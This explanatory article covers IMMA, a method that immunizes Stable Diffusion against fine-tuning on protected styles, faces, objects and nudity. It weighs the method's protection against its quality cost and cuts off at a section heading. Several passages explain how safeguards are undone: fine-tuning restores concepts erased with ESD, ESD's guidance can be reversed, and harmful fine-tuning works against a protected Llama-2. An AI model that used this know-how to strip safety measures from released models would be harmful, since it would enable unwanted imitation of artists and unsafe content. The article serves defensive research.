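# Immunizing diffusion models against fine-tuning on protected concepts, and what it costs in general quality

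## How image models are fine-tuned and what immunization is meant to prevent

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training; Stable Diffusion is the best-known example. Anyone who downloads the weights can train them further on a few pictures of their own, which is called fine-tuning. A hobbyist can use fine-tuning to teach the model to draw her own dog, but people can also use it to teach the model a living illustrator's style without the illustrator's consent, a real person's face, or nudity that the developer had worked to remove.

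To immunize a model, the developer changes its weights before release. The change is meant to make later fine-tuning on a protected concept (a style, a person, an object or a kind of content that the model should not be able to learn) yield noise or poor images. *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) proposed this for text-to-image models after noting that existing barriers achieve little, since users can ignore a licence and delete a safety filter from code that they run themselves. The model uses the same weights to draw the protected concept and everything else, so a change that spoils its images of that concept may well spoil its other images too.

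### How a diffusion model learns and draws

Training repeats one exercise many times over. The developer takes a picture, mixes random noise into it, and trains the network to predict the noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version that matters here. Call the picture $x_0$, draw a step number $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, and draw noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, one value for each entry of the picture. The noised picture is then

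$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the factors $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_t$, where $\alpha_s=1-\beta_s$ and $\beta_s$ is the small amount of noise that step $s$ adds. It lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as $t$ grows. Ho and colleagues used $T=1000$ steps and let $\beta_s$ rise from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, the original picture has a weight of about 0.28 in the mixture at step 500 and less than 0.01 at step 1000, when almost only noise remains.

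The network receives the noised picture, the step number and an encoding of the caption, and returns a guess at the noise. Its training signal is the noise-prediction loss, which Zheng and Yeh write as

$$L(x,c;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\,\right].$$

Here $x$ is the training picture, $c$ the encoded caption and $\theta$ the weights of the model. The term $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$ is the predicted noise, and the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared differences between prediction and truth. The factor $w_t$ sets how much each noise level counts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random steps and random noise. Ho and colleagues obtained their best pictures with every $w_t$ equal to 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, that choice gave an FID of 3.17, against 13.51 when they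 trained on the theoretically derived weights. (FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures lie from those of real ones, so lower is better.)

Stable Diffusion does this with a compressed version of the picture. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an encoder that shrinks a picture to a smaller array, called the latent, and a decoder that restores the picture from it. The diffusion model works only on latents. The formulas stay the same, with the latent in place of the picture.

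To draw, the model runs the process backwards. The sampling loop starts from pure noise $x_T$ and, for $t=T, T-1,\dots,1$, computes

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\right)+\sigma_t z .$$

Each pass subtracts a little of the predicted noise, rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds a small amount of fresh noise, $\sigma_t z$. The decoder then turns the final latent into pixels. In practice, the network predicts the noise twice in each pass, once with the prompt and once without it. The loop uses the prediction without the prompt, plus the difference between the two multiplied by a factor greater than 1. This is called classifier-free guidance, and it makes the image follow the prompt more closely.

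The sampling loop uses the network only to predict noise. If the predictions are wrong for some prompt, an error enters at every step, and the result is a bad picture or no recognizable picture. Fine-tuning corrects wrong predictions by lowering the noise-prediction loss on new examples. An immunized model therefore has to start from weights at which fine-tuning does not correct the predictions for the protected concept.

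The prompt enters the network through its cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors $\tau(y)$, roughly one for each word, and each cross-attention layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(x_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y),$$

where $\varphi(x_t)$ stands for the features of the half-finished image, $d$ for the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ for trained matrices. In plain terms, each location in the image has a query, each word has a key, and the location takes in a blend of the words' values in proportion to how well query and key match. These layers are one part of a large network. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, puts Stable Diffusion at about 860 million parameters in the image network and 123 million in the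 text encoder.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) describes the cross-attention layers as a "gateway to the prompt". It compares two similar car pictures generated from different prompts. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the word "car" was in the prompt, while the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to each other, contributed either way. The cross-attention layers are therefore an obvious starting point for a defender who wants to change what a model generates for a name, and most immunization methods, including IMMA, change them.

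The newer models Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the older image network with a transformer that uses separate sets of weights for text and image tokens (*Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, 2025). Kim, Choi and colleagues note in *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) that FLUX.1 [dev] also has a different training objective, flow matching. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may therefore not carry over to these newer models.

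### LoRA, DreamBooth and Textual Inversion

The three common ways of fine-tuning an image model all lower the noise-prediction loss on a small set of new pictures, but they change different parameters.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A layer with a $k \times d$ weight matrix $W_0$ instead uses $W_0+BA$, where $B$ is $k \times r$, $A$ is $r \times d$, and $r$ is much smaller than $k$ or $d$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and $r=4$, this means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million. As *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, $B$ usually starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before, and after training the user can merge $BA$ into the weights so that running the model takes no extra computation. The method was first used on language models, and *LoRA* (2021) reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than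 full fine-tuning on GPT-3.

DreamBooth updates the model's weights directly. According to the survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), the user supplies about three to five pictures of a subject and pairs them with a prompt that combines a unique identifier with the subject's class name, such as "A [V] dog". After training, using "[V]" in a prompt makes the model generate that particular dog. Sources differ on how many of the parameters are trained. *DreamTuner* (2023), a later paper whose method builds on the same procedure, describes DreamBooth as training all of them, including the text encoder. Zheng and Yeh say in one place that it tunes a subset, such as the cross-attention layers, and in another that it modifies all the parameters. They also test a hybrid, DreamBooth LoRA, which uses the DreamBooth prompts but trains only low-rank additions to the cross-attention layers.

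Textual Inversion adds one new word to the model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, the vector that represents it, until the model draws the subject when the word appears in a prompt. The network's weights stay unchanged.

Textual Inversion leaves the released weights unchanged, while DreamBooth can overwrite the weights a defender has modified and LoRA can add a correction to them. One would therefore expect immunization to hold up best against Textual Inversion.

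### Why erasing a concept does not settle the matter

The obvious alternative to immunization is to delete the concept from the model. This is concept erasure, and the method in the experiments that follow is ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced. It needs the name of the concept and no pictures. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and fine-tunes a second copy with weights $\theta$. At each training step the second copy produces a half-finished picture $x_t$ of the concept $c$. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in it twice, once with the name of the concept and once with no prompt, and the second copy learns to match the target

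$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\right].$$

The bracketed term is what the concept's name adds to the prediction. ESD reverses its sign, so the name steers the image away from the concept with strength $\eta$. Training takes 1,000 steps. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits artists' names. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits nudity, which can appear in images even when users don't request it.

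ESD works well when judged only by prompting. Gandikota and colleagues had 13 people rate from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by a given artist. Real works by the artists averaged only 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, and pictures generated after ESD-x averaged 1.12. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, ESD reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

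Erasing a concept also damages concepts it does not target. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes, one model for each class, the share of correctly recognizable pictures fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased class and from 78.2% to 63.2% for the other nine. As erasure gets stronger, this damage grows faster than the amount erased. In their nudity experiments, an erasure strength of $\eta=1$ removed 83% of cases and reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, $\eta=3$ removed 88% and reduced it by 14%, and $\eta=10$ removed 92% and reduced it by 34%. A model that undergoes erasure before immunization therefore already has this loss when immunization begins.

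Fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept. The ESD paper's claim that users cannot circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights, is fair only for prompts and filters. Zheng and Yeh found that a few epochs of LoRA on pictures of the erased object raised the average share of pictures in which it was recognizable from 1.3% to 45.5%. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) describes a more direct attack, which switches ESD's guidance from negative back to positive and fine-tunes the erased model towards the concept.

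Fine-tuning can restore an erased concept even when no one is trying to. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. A face classifier recognized the erased people in 14% of the pictures after erasure with ESD, and in 95% after the unrelated fine-tuning. The corresponding figure rose from 19% to 99% for three erased kinds of object (cars, ships and birds) and from 55% to 84% for unsafe content. Their analysis of a simplified linear model suggests an explanation. Some of the concept inevitably returns if fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that overlap at all with those that erasure suppressed.

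Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned nudity-erased models on pictures of Pokémon. When they used LoRA for both the erasure and the later training, the share of images flagged as unsafe for work rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. The unsafe images appeared before the model had picked up the cartoon style, and Kim and colleagues conjecture that the weights first drift back towards their state before the erasure. But when they erased by full fine-tuning and then trained with LoRA, the share fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.9%.

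Some erasure methods are less fragile than ESD. UCE edits the cross-attention weights by a formula, without a training loop. When Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model erased with UCE, recognition of the erased celebrities rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%. The figure for unsafe content also changed little, from 65% before fine-tuning to 67% after, but UCE had erased little of that content to begin with. These tests used harmless updates, so the results are little evidence of how UCE would hold up against the user immunization is meant to stop, who deliberately restores a concept by fine-tuning on pictures of it.

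### Changing the artist's pictures or changing the model

Before immunization, the main technical defence against unwanted fine-tuning was data poisoning. Tools such as Glaze and MIST add a pattern to a picture, too faint for people to notice, that makes a model trained on the picture confuse its style or content with something else. The artist runs the tool on each work before posting it, and the tool does not alter the model itself.

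Zheng and Yeh object to data poisoning chiefly because it makes the people whose work is at risk responsible for enforcement, whereas immunization gives that responsibility to the developer who releases the model. Data poisoning also cannot protect pictures that are already online without the pattern, and, as Gandikota and colleagues point out, it cannot remove a style a model has already learned.

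Data poisoning is also easy to undo. In Zheng and Yeh's comparison, MIST did impede Textual Inversion: for seven of ten subjects, most of the 30 raters found the generated pictures better and closer to the original without MIST. JPEG compression of the protected pictures then undid the effect, a weakness that MIST's developers had already reported. In further examples, MIST also failed to stop DreamBooth. Zheng and Yeh are proponents of the rival approach, IMMA, whose own resistance to JPEG depends on including compressed pictures in the immunization training. Still, the asymmetry between the two approaches is real, because someone who wants to misuse a poisoned picture has the picture and can process it in any way before training.

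The same goes for an immunized model, since the user has its weights too. Immunization also depends on the developer, who has to know in advance which concepts to protect and needs pictures of each. An artist can use Glaze without anyone's consent, but immunization protects her only if the developer applies it, and only in that model. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without immunization are still in circulation, and someone who wants to imitate her can use one of those. Immunization therefore makes the most sense for new models that are better than anything already released.

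### What an immunized model must do, and how to measure it

An immunized model has to meet three requirements. Fine-tuning it on the protected concept must fail. It must keep its generation quality, meaning that it still draws other concepts well without further training. It must also keep its benign adaptability, meaning that users can still fine-tune it on other concepts, such as their own dog, about as easily as before.

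It is easy to make a model fail on the protected concept if nothing else matters. A network with random weights could not learn an artist's style from twenty pictures, but it would be worthless. An immunized model must also still draw other concepts well and still learn them through fine-tuning, and it can meet one of these requirements without the other. It might draw golf balls as well as before but respond badly to any new training, because the change that blocks one kind of learning has blocked learning in general. An experiment that only prompts the released model would miss this. The model can also draw some object poorly but recover the ability after a little fine-tuning.

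To find out whether fine-tuning has failed, researchers compare the pictures from the fine-tuned model with reference pictures of the protected concept. They mostly use three measures of likeness:

- CLIP similarity compares two pictures by the features that they produce in CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, so it responds mainly to what a picture shows.
- DINO similarity does the same with DINO, a network that learned from pictures without captions or labels, and it separates one particular dog from another better than CLIP does.
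- LPIPS is a distance between the responses of an image-recognition network to two pictures, adjusted to agree with human judgements of likeness. Since a small distance means a close likeness, Zheng and Yeh report 1 − LPIPS, so that higher means more alike on all three measures.

From any of these Zheng and Yeh compute the Similarity Gap Ratio, or SGR, which gives the percentage by which immunization lowers the likeness:

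$$\mathrm{SGR}=\frac{M(x_r,x_A)-M(x_r,x_I)}{M(x_r,x_A)} .$$

$M$ is the chosen similarity measure, and $x_r$ are the reference pictures. $x_A$ are the pictures the model generates after fine-tuning without immunization, and $x_I$ are those it generates after the same fine-tuning with immunization. If the similarity is 0.80 without immunization and 0.60 with it, SGR is (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80, or 25%. A higher SGR means more protection, and a negative SGR means the fine-tuned model's pictures were closer to the protected concept with immunization than without.

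An SGR of 25% means that immunization lowered similarity by a quarter, not that it worked a quarter of the time. An SGR of 100% is usually out of reach because even unrelated pictures share some features, so their similarity is seldom zero. Suppose unrelated pictures score 0.50 on some measure, and fine-tuning the ordinary model produces a score of 0.80. Immunization that made fine-tuning fail completely would lower the score from 0.80 to 0.50, giving an SGR of only 37.5%. This minimum similarity differs between measures, so an SGR based on CLIP is not on the same scale as one based on DINO. SGR also assumes that fine-tuning succeeds on the ordinary model. If it doesn't, immunization has no likeness to remove, and the ratio means little.

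## How IMMA makes fine-tuning fail

In IMMA, short for "Immunizing text-to-image Models against Malicious Adaptation", the developer repeats two steps many times. They first fine-tune the model on the protected concept as a user would, then change the weights they plan to release so that this fine-tuning leaves a larger error.

### The bi-level program

Zheng and Yeh write this as a bi-level program, an optimization problem with a second one inside it:

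$$\max_{\theta\in S}\; L_A(x'_I,c';\theta,\phi^\star)\quad\text{such that}\quad \phi^\star=\arg\min_{\phi}\; L_A(x'_A,c';\theta,\phi).$$

Here $L_A$ is the noise-prediction loss that fine-tuning method $A$ uses, and $c'$ is the encoded prompt for the protected concept. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $S$ marks those that IMMA may change. Fine-tuning changes the parameters $\phi$. Both $x'_A$ and $x'_I$ are samples from the same small set of pictures of the protected concept.

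The inner level, on the right, is the user's fine-tuning, which holds $\theta$ fixed and finds the $\phi$ with the lowest loss. The outer level then changes $\theta$ to raise the loss that remains after fine-tuning. This reverses the aim of MAML, a meta-learning method that searches for initial weights from which a model can learn new tasks in a few steps. IMMA instead searches for initial weights that make the model learn one particular task badly. *GIFT* (2025), which proposes a later immunization method, describes IMMA as inspired by MAML.

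How much the developer can achieve depends on $\phi$, which in DreamBooth consists of the model's own weights. If a user could change all of them and train without limit, they could reach the same best weights from any $\theta$, so the developer could not raise the lowest reachable loss. Immunization against DreamBooth can therefore work only because real users stop after a limited number of steps, or because their training gets stuck before it reaches those weights.

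In LoRA, $\phi$ is the pair of small matrices that the method adds to each layer. A rank-4 addition cannot exactly reverse a change to a weight matrix if that change has rank higher than 4, so the developer may be able to raise the loss that remains even after long training. In Textual Inversion, $\phi$ is a single word vector, which gives the developer the most scope to raise this loss.

The program has no term for other concepts, so any change that raises the remaining loss counts as an improvement, whatever else it does to the model. The loss is a squared error, so it has no upper limit. How far the weights move depends on the step size and on when the developer stops.

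### The algorithm, line by line

The algorithm starts with $\theta$ at the pre-trained weights, or at the weights of an erased model, and with $\phi$ at whatever values the fine-tuning method normally starts from. Each round then has five steps:

1. Draw a batch $x'_A$ for fine-tuning and a batch $x'_I$ for immunization, independently of each other.
2. Set $\phi$ to the value it had after fine-tuning in the previous round.
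3. Take one gradient step on $\phi$ that lowers $L_A(x'_A,c';\theta,\phi)$.
4. Wherever $\phi$ and $\theta$ share a weight, copy the new value from $\phi$ into $\theta$.
5. Take one gradient step on $\theta$, in the cross-attention layers only, that raises $L_A(x'_I,c';\theta,\phi)$.

After the last round, the developer releases $\theta$ and discards anything that exists only in $\phi$, such as a LoRA adapter or a new word vector.

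Zheng and Yeh don't explain why they draw the batches for the inner and outer steps independently. A likely reason is that if both steps used the same picture, the outer step would partly respond to details specific to that picture. With a different picture, the outer step raises the error on whatever the inner step has learned about the concept in general.

Solving the inner level for the best possible $\phi$ would require a complete fine-tuning run in every round. Zheng and Yeh say this would take too much computation, so they use a single gradient step instead. One step barely trains $\phi$, so the outer step would be countering only very weak fine-tuning.

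IMMA strengthens the simulated fine-tuning it trains against by carrying the inner parameters $\phi$ over from one round to the next. In theory, $\phi$ should start afresh each round, since a real user would start from the released weights. With the carryover, $\phi$ has had 500 steps of fine-tuning by round 500, although $\theta$ has changed in the meantime. Zheng and Yeh found that this makes the inner level converge faster. They suspect this is because one outer step changes $\theta$ very little, so the old $\phi$ still nearly fits.

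DreamBooth changes weights that also belong to $\theta$, so the developer can compute the outer step in two ways. One is to keep the fine-tuned weights as a separate copy and take the gradient ascent step from the original $\theta$. The other is to write the fine-tuned values into $\theta$ first and take the step from there. Zheng and Yeh found that the second works better. LoRA and Textual Inversion train only new parameters, so they should have no fine-tuned values to copy into $\theta$.

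Zheng and Yeh tested the carry-over and the overwriting by removing each in turn. They immunized a model against DreamBooth on pictures of one particular car and followed CLIP similarity over 100 epochs of fine-tuning. With either step missing, DreamBooth learned the car. They conclude that both steps are necessary, but one subject and one measure are limited evidence for that. Of ten subjects, the car was also the one on which IMMA worked best against DreamBooth by that measure. The test therefore shows that the two steps can matter, but not how much they contribute where the protection is weaker.

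Zheng and Yeh use Adam for the outer, upward step. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients still move.

The step treats $\phi$ as fixed. Changing $\theta$ also changes where the fine-tuning ends up, and the exact derivative of the outer objective would include that effect. Leaving it out wouldn't change the derivative if the inner training had reached its minimum on the same pictures, because at a minimum a small change in $\phi$ doesn't affect the loss. After a few single steps this is only roughly true. Leaving the effect out means each round needs only two ordinary gradient computations and no second derivatives.

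That means IMMA needs little compute. For immunization against relearning with LoRA, Zheng and Yeh report 1,000 training steps with one picture per batch, which took 6 minutes and 15 GB of memory on a single Nvidia A30, a data-centre graphics card. They used 20 pictures for each concept, so each picture would be used about 50 times in each role. They describe the running time and memory as comparable to those of the fine-tuning method itself, and they kept the same settings across all datasets for a given method. The time and memory required are therefore no reason for a developer with one protected concept to skip immunization.

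The inner level simulates one attack, with one fine-tuning method, one set of images and one learning rate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that the protection weakens when the real fine-tuning differs from the simulated one.

### What one round does to the weights

Zheng and Yeh describe the two steps but do not combine them into one formula. A short calculation can combine them under three simplifying assumptions that Zheng and Yeh do not make: both steps are plain gradient steps, both use the same batch, and fine-tuning changes exactly the weights that IMMA changes. The last assumption is closest to true for DreamBooth.

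The pseudocode is unclear about shared weights. If it is taken literally, the carry-over returns $\phi$ to its value before the most recent outer step, and the overwriting then copies $\phi$ into $\theta$ after one more step of fine-tuning. This would discard the outer step in every round but the last. The calculation assumes that there is only one copy of each shared weight, so every step starts where the previous one ended.

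Let $L(\theta)$ be the noise-prediction loss on the protected concept. Let $g$ be its gradient, the list of slopes with one entry for each weight, and let $H$ be its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the change in the gradient as the weights move. The inner step has size $b$ and the outer step has size $a$. Fine-tuning first moves the weights downhill:

$$\theta_1=\theta-b\,g.$$

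The outer step then moves them uphill, using the gradient at the new position:

$$\theta_2=\theta_1+a\,\nabla L(\theta_1).$$

For a small $b$, the gradient at $\theta_1$ is approximately $g-bHg$. Substituting this gives the net effect of the round:

$$\theta_2\approx\theta+(a-b)\,g-ab\,Hg .$$

If the outer step is larger than the inner one, the term $(a-b)\,g$ increases the loss, and the model gets worse at predicting noise in pictures of the protected concept. If the two steps are equal, the term is zero. If the inner step is larger, the term trains the model on the concept it is supposed to block.

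The term $-ab\,Hg$ moves the weights towards places where the gradient $g$ is shorter, because $Hg$ is half the gradient of $\lVert g\rVert^2$, the squared length of $g$. A user's fine-tuning also follows $g$, so each step does less when $g$ is shorter. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation on language models. It estimates the gradient of $\lVert g\rVert^2$ without computing $H$, by comparing the gradient at the current weights with the gradient a small step downhill. An IMMA round also evaluates the gradient a small step downhill, which is why the term appears even though nobody added it explicitly.

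A small gradient alone doesn't protect the model, because the gradient is also small at the bottom of the loss, where the model has learned the concept perfectly. The one-weight loss $L=\theta^2/2$ has its minimum at zero, slope $\theta$ and second derivative 1, so each round multiplies $\theta$ by $(1+a)(1-b)$. With $a=b=0.1$ that factor is 0.99, and the model slowly learns the protected concept. The term $-ab\,Hg$ pushes downhill where the loss curves upwards like a bowl, and uphill where the loss levels off towards a plateau. The ascent therefore has to move the weights out of the bowl before the two terms work together.

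The actual algorithm uses independent batches, but the formula still holds on average, with $g$ and $H$ computed over all the pictures. Adam makes more of a difference because it gives each weight its own step size and enlarges steps where gradients are small, so $a$ varies across weights and over time.

For LoRA the result is different, because the downhill steps go into an adapter that the developer later discards. In the first round, with the added matrix $B$ starting at zero, the same calculation gives

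$$\theta_2\approx\theta+a\,g-ab\,HPg,$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the gradient that the adapter can follow. No $-b\,g$ appears, so the released weights take the whole of the ascent and nothing pulls them back. One would therefore expect immunization against LoRA to push the loss higher than immunization against DreamBooth with the same step sizes.

The calculation may also explain the overwriting test. If the outer step ignores the fine-tuned values of the shared weights, it uses the gradient at their old values, and the round reduces to $\theta+a\,g$, which is pure gradient ascent. That would fit Zheng and Yeh's finding that DreamBooth learned the car once they removed the overwriting. But they do not measure gradients before and after immunization, so it is unclear how much of IMMA's protection comes from a higher loss and how much from a smaller gradient.

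### Why a higher loss is weak protection

A model with a very high loss on a concept need not take very long to learn it, as the one-weight loss $L=\theta^2/2$ shows. Suppose a user runs gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and counts the concept as learned once $\theta$ is below 0.1. The slope is $\theta$, so each step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9. The user needs 22 steps from $\theta=1$, where the loss is 0.5, and 44 steps from $\theta=10$, where the loss is 50. The starting loss is a hundred times higher in the second case, but the number of steps only doubles. Another hundredfold increase would add another 22 steps.

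This happens because a steeper slope makes for larger steps. A model that is far from the solution on a bowl-shaped loss also moves towards it faster. The general result that Nguyen and colleagues start from has the same form:

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\left(1-\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^{t}\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the position after $t$ steps, $\theta^*$ is the minimum, and $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. The starting distance only multiplies the bound, while the number of steps is in the exponent, so the number of steps needed to guarantee success grows with the logarithm of the distance. The ratio of the curvatures matters more, and *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng et al., 2025) bases its analysis of immunization for linear models on this ratio.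 The bound assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped everywhere, which isn't true for image networks, so it suggests what can happen but doesn't predict what Stable Diffusion will do.

Erased models are probably a real example of this. ESD deliberately makes the model's predictions wrong for a concept's name, but a few epochs of LoRA were still enough to bring the concept back. Zheng and Yeh also found that raising the loss alone, using a version of IMMA with only the outer level, ruined the model for other concepts.

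A small gradient can be a much bigger obstacle. Take the loss $L=1-e^{-\theta^2/2}$, which looks like a bowl near zero and levels off at 1. With the same learning rate and target as before, the user needs 25 steps from $\theta=1$ but more than 2,200 from $\theta=4$, although the starting loss is only about two and a half times as high. The slope at $\theta=4$ is about 0.001, so the user spends nearly all of those steps crossing the flat part.

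Some evidence for this comes from language models. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with a term that penalizes how much one small step of harmful fine-tuning lowers the loss, which is effectively a penalty on the length of the gradient. They then fine-tuned the model on a mathematics dataset in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. The model gave harmful responses to 10.4% of malicious prompts, compared with 23.9% without the term. A term that acts on curvature reduced the rate only to 20.1%, and the two terms together reduced it to 3.7%. Nguyen and colleagues penalized the gradient directly, whereas in IMMA the effect is a by-product of two opposing steps and may be much weaker.

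Even a flat region only delays a user. In the example above, a learning rate ten times as high cuts the 2,200 steps to about 220. Adam also helps the user because it compensates for small gradients. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned their protected model on only harmful examples, using a close relative of Adam, 1.0% of its responses were harmful after 5 epochs, 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. Five times the learning rate raised the share from 1.0% to 34.3%. They conclude that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. The same is probably true of IMMA, at least against methods that can change all the weights, because with enough steps those methods can in principle reach any solution.

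### Why the output can be noise

The sampling loop connects the training loss that immunization acts on to the pictures a user sees. Zheng and Yeh do not analyse this connection, so the following explanation fits their method but is not a result they tested.

Each pass of the loop divides the half-finished picture by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, which is slightly less than 1, so everything in the picture gets a little larger. Normally, subtracting the predicted noise balances this growth. In the extreme case where a network always predicted zero noise, the loop would subtract nothing and only enlarge the picture's contents. Over 1,000 steps on the schedule described earlier, the starting noise would grow more than a hundredfold, and the decoder would receive only that noise and the fresh noise added along the way.

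An immunized network will seldom be as wrong as that, and one wrong prediction does little harm. Halfway through the same schedule, a pass shifts the picture by only about 1% of the error in the prediction. The damage builds up over many passes. Immunization changes the weights that process the prompt, and the prompt is the same in every pass, so the errors are likely to point in similar directions and add up, rather than partly cancel as random errors would. After enough wrong passes, the half-finished picture also no longer looks like the noisy pictures the network was trained on, which makes its next prediction even less reliable.

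Classifier-free guidance can amplify prediction errors. If the prediction with the prompt is wrong but the one without it is good, a guidance factor of 7 makes the error seven times as large, and the picture would still fail.

Noise is only one possible result. For artists' styles, Zheng and Yeh report that after fine-tuning, the immunized model produced either a lower-quality image or an unrelated one. For personal subjects, the model either failed to learn the subject or produced unrealistic images. Two things could explain why the output is not always noise. The user's fine-tuning will have corrected part of the error before anyone generates an image, and an error that is large only at some noise levels can spoil the details while leaving the composition intact, or the reverse. The network can also produce an unrelated image by removing the noise properly but steering towards the wrong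 picture, and its loss on pictures of the protected concept will still be high.

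## IMMA on erased models: protection gained and accuracy lost

Zheng and Yeh's first experiments test relearning, the return of an erased concept after fine-tuning. A developer erases a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, runs IMMA on the erased model and releases the result. A user then fine-tunes it with LoRA on pictures of the concept. For comparison, a second model goes through the same erasure and fine-tuning without IMMA.

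### The set-up

Zheng and Yeh tested IMMA on nudity, ten object classes from ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and the styles of eight artists, from Van Gogh and Monet to contemporary illustrators such as Kelly McKernan. For each class or style, Stable Diffusion generated 20 pictures before the erasure, and IMMA trained on those. The simulated user fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 20 other generated pictures for 20 epochs, or passes through all the pictures.

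The two sets have to be different, because otherwise IMMA might pass the test by blocking only the 20 images it had trained on. In most other respects, the fine-tuning IMMA simulated matched the user's. Both used LoRA, and both trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion. Someone who wanted to imitate McKernan would more likely train on her actual paintings, with their own prompt and settings. Since immunization tends to weaken when the real fine-tuning differs from the simulated one, these results are close to a best case for IMMA.

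### Ten object classes

For the objects, Zheng and Yeh prompted each model with the class name, such as "a parachute", and ran 500 pictures through ResNet-50, an image classifier that sorts pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy is the share of pictures that ResNet-50 assigns to the class in the prompt.

After three epochs of LoRA, accuracy on the erased class averaged 45.5% without IMMA and 2.2% with it. But the immunized models became worse at drawing the other nine classes, where accuracy fell from 70.6% to 49.3%.

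The table gives Zheng and Yeh's figures for each class, in per cent. The gain is the accuracy on the erased class after LoRA without IMMA, minus the accuracy with it. The loss is the drop in accuracy on the other nine classes. Both are in percentage points.

| Erased class | Erased class, after ESD | After LoRA, no IMMA | After LoRA, with IMMA | Gain | Other nine, after ESD | Other nine, after ESD and IMMA | Cost |
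|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 72.0 | 46.4 | 25.6 |
| Garbage truck | 3.0 | 40.8 | 7.6 | 33.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 | 38.3 |
| Gas pump | 0.0 | 63.4 | 0.0 | 63.4 | 62.7 | 39.8 | 22.9 |
| Chain saw | 0.0 | 15.2 | 0.8 | 14.4 | 79.3 | 52.5 | 26.8 |
| English springer | 0.4 | 15.6 | 0.8 | 14.8 | 67.2 | 49.6 | 17.6 |
| Golf ball | 0.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 56.4 | 36.7 | 19.7 |
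| Church | 5.6 | 73.4 | 11.8 | 61.6 | 82.3 | 70.0 | 12.3 |
| French horn | 0.2 | 80.2 | 0.4 | 79.8 | 64.9 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Parachute | 2.0 | 91.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 | 78.8 | 58.9 | 19.9 |
| Tench (a fish) | 1.0 | 50.8 | 0.4 | 50.4 | 78.0 | 55.5 | 22.5 |
| Average | 1.3 | 45.5 | 2.2 | 43.3 | 70.6 | 49.3 | 21.3 |

IMMA removed about 95% of the accuracy that LoRA would otherwise have restored to the erased class, and about 30% of the accuracy on the other classes. If it had damaged all classes equally, the erased class would have recovered to about 32% accuracy, so the protection is not just a side effect of a worse model. Still, 30% is a large loss for unrelated objects. After immunization against garbage trucks, the classifier recognized only a quarter of the pictures of churches, fish, dogs and the other classes, down from nearly two thirds. The main thing these classes share with garbage trucks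 is the set of cross-attention layers that IMMA changes.

Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this as a limitation, writing that "IMMA roughly trades off 43% in the target concept for 20% in other concepts."

### Why there is no fixed exchange rate

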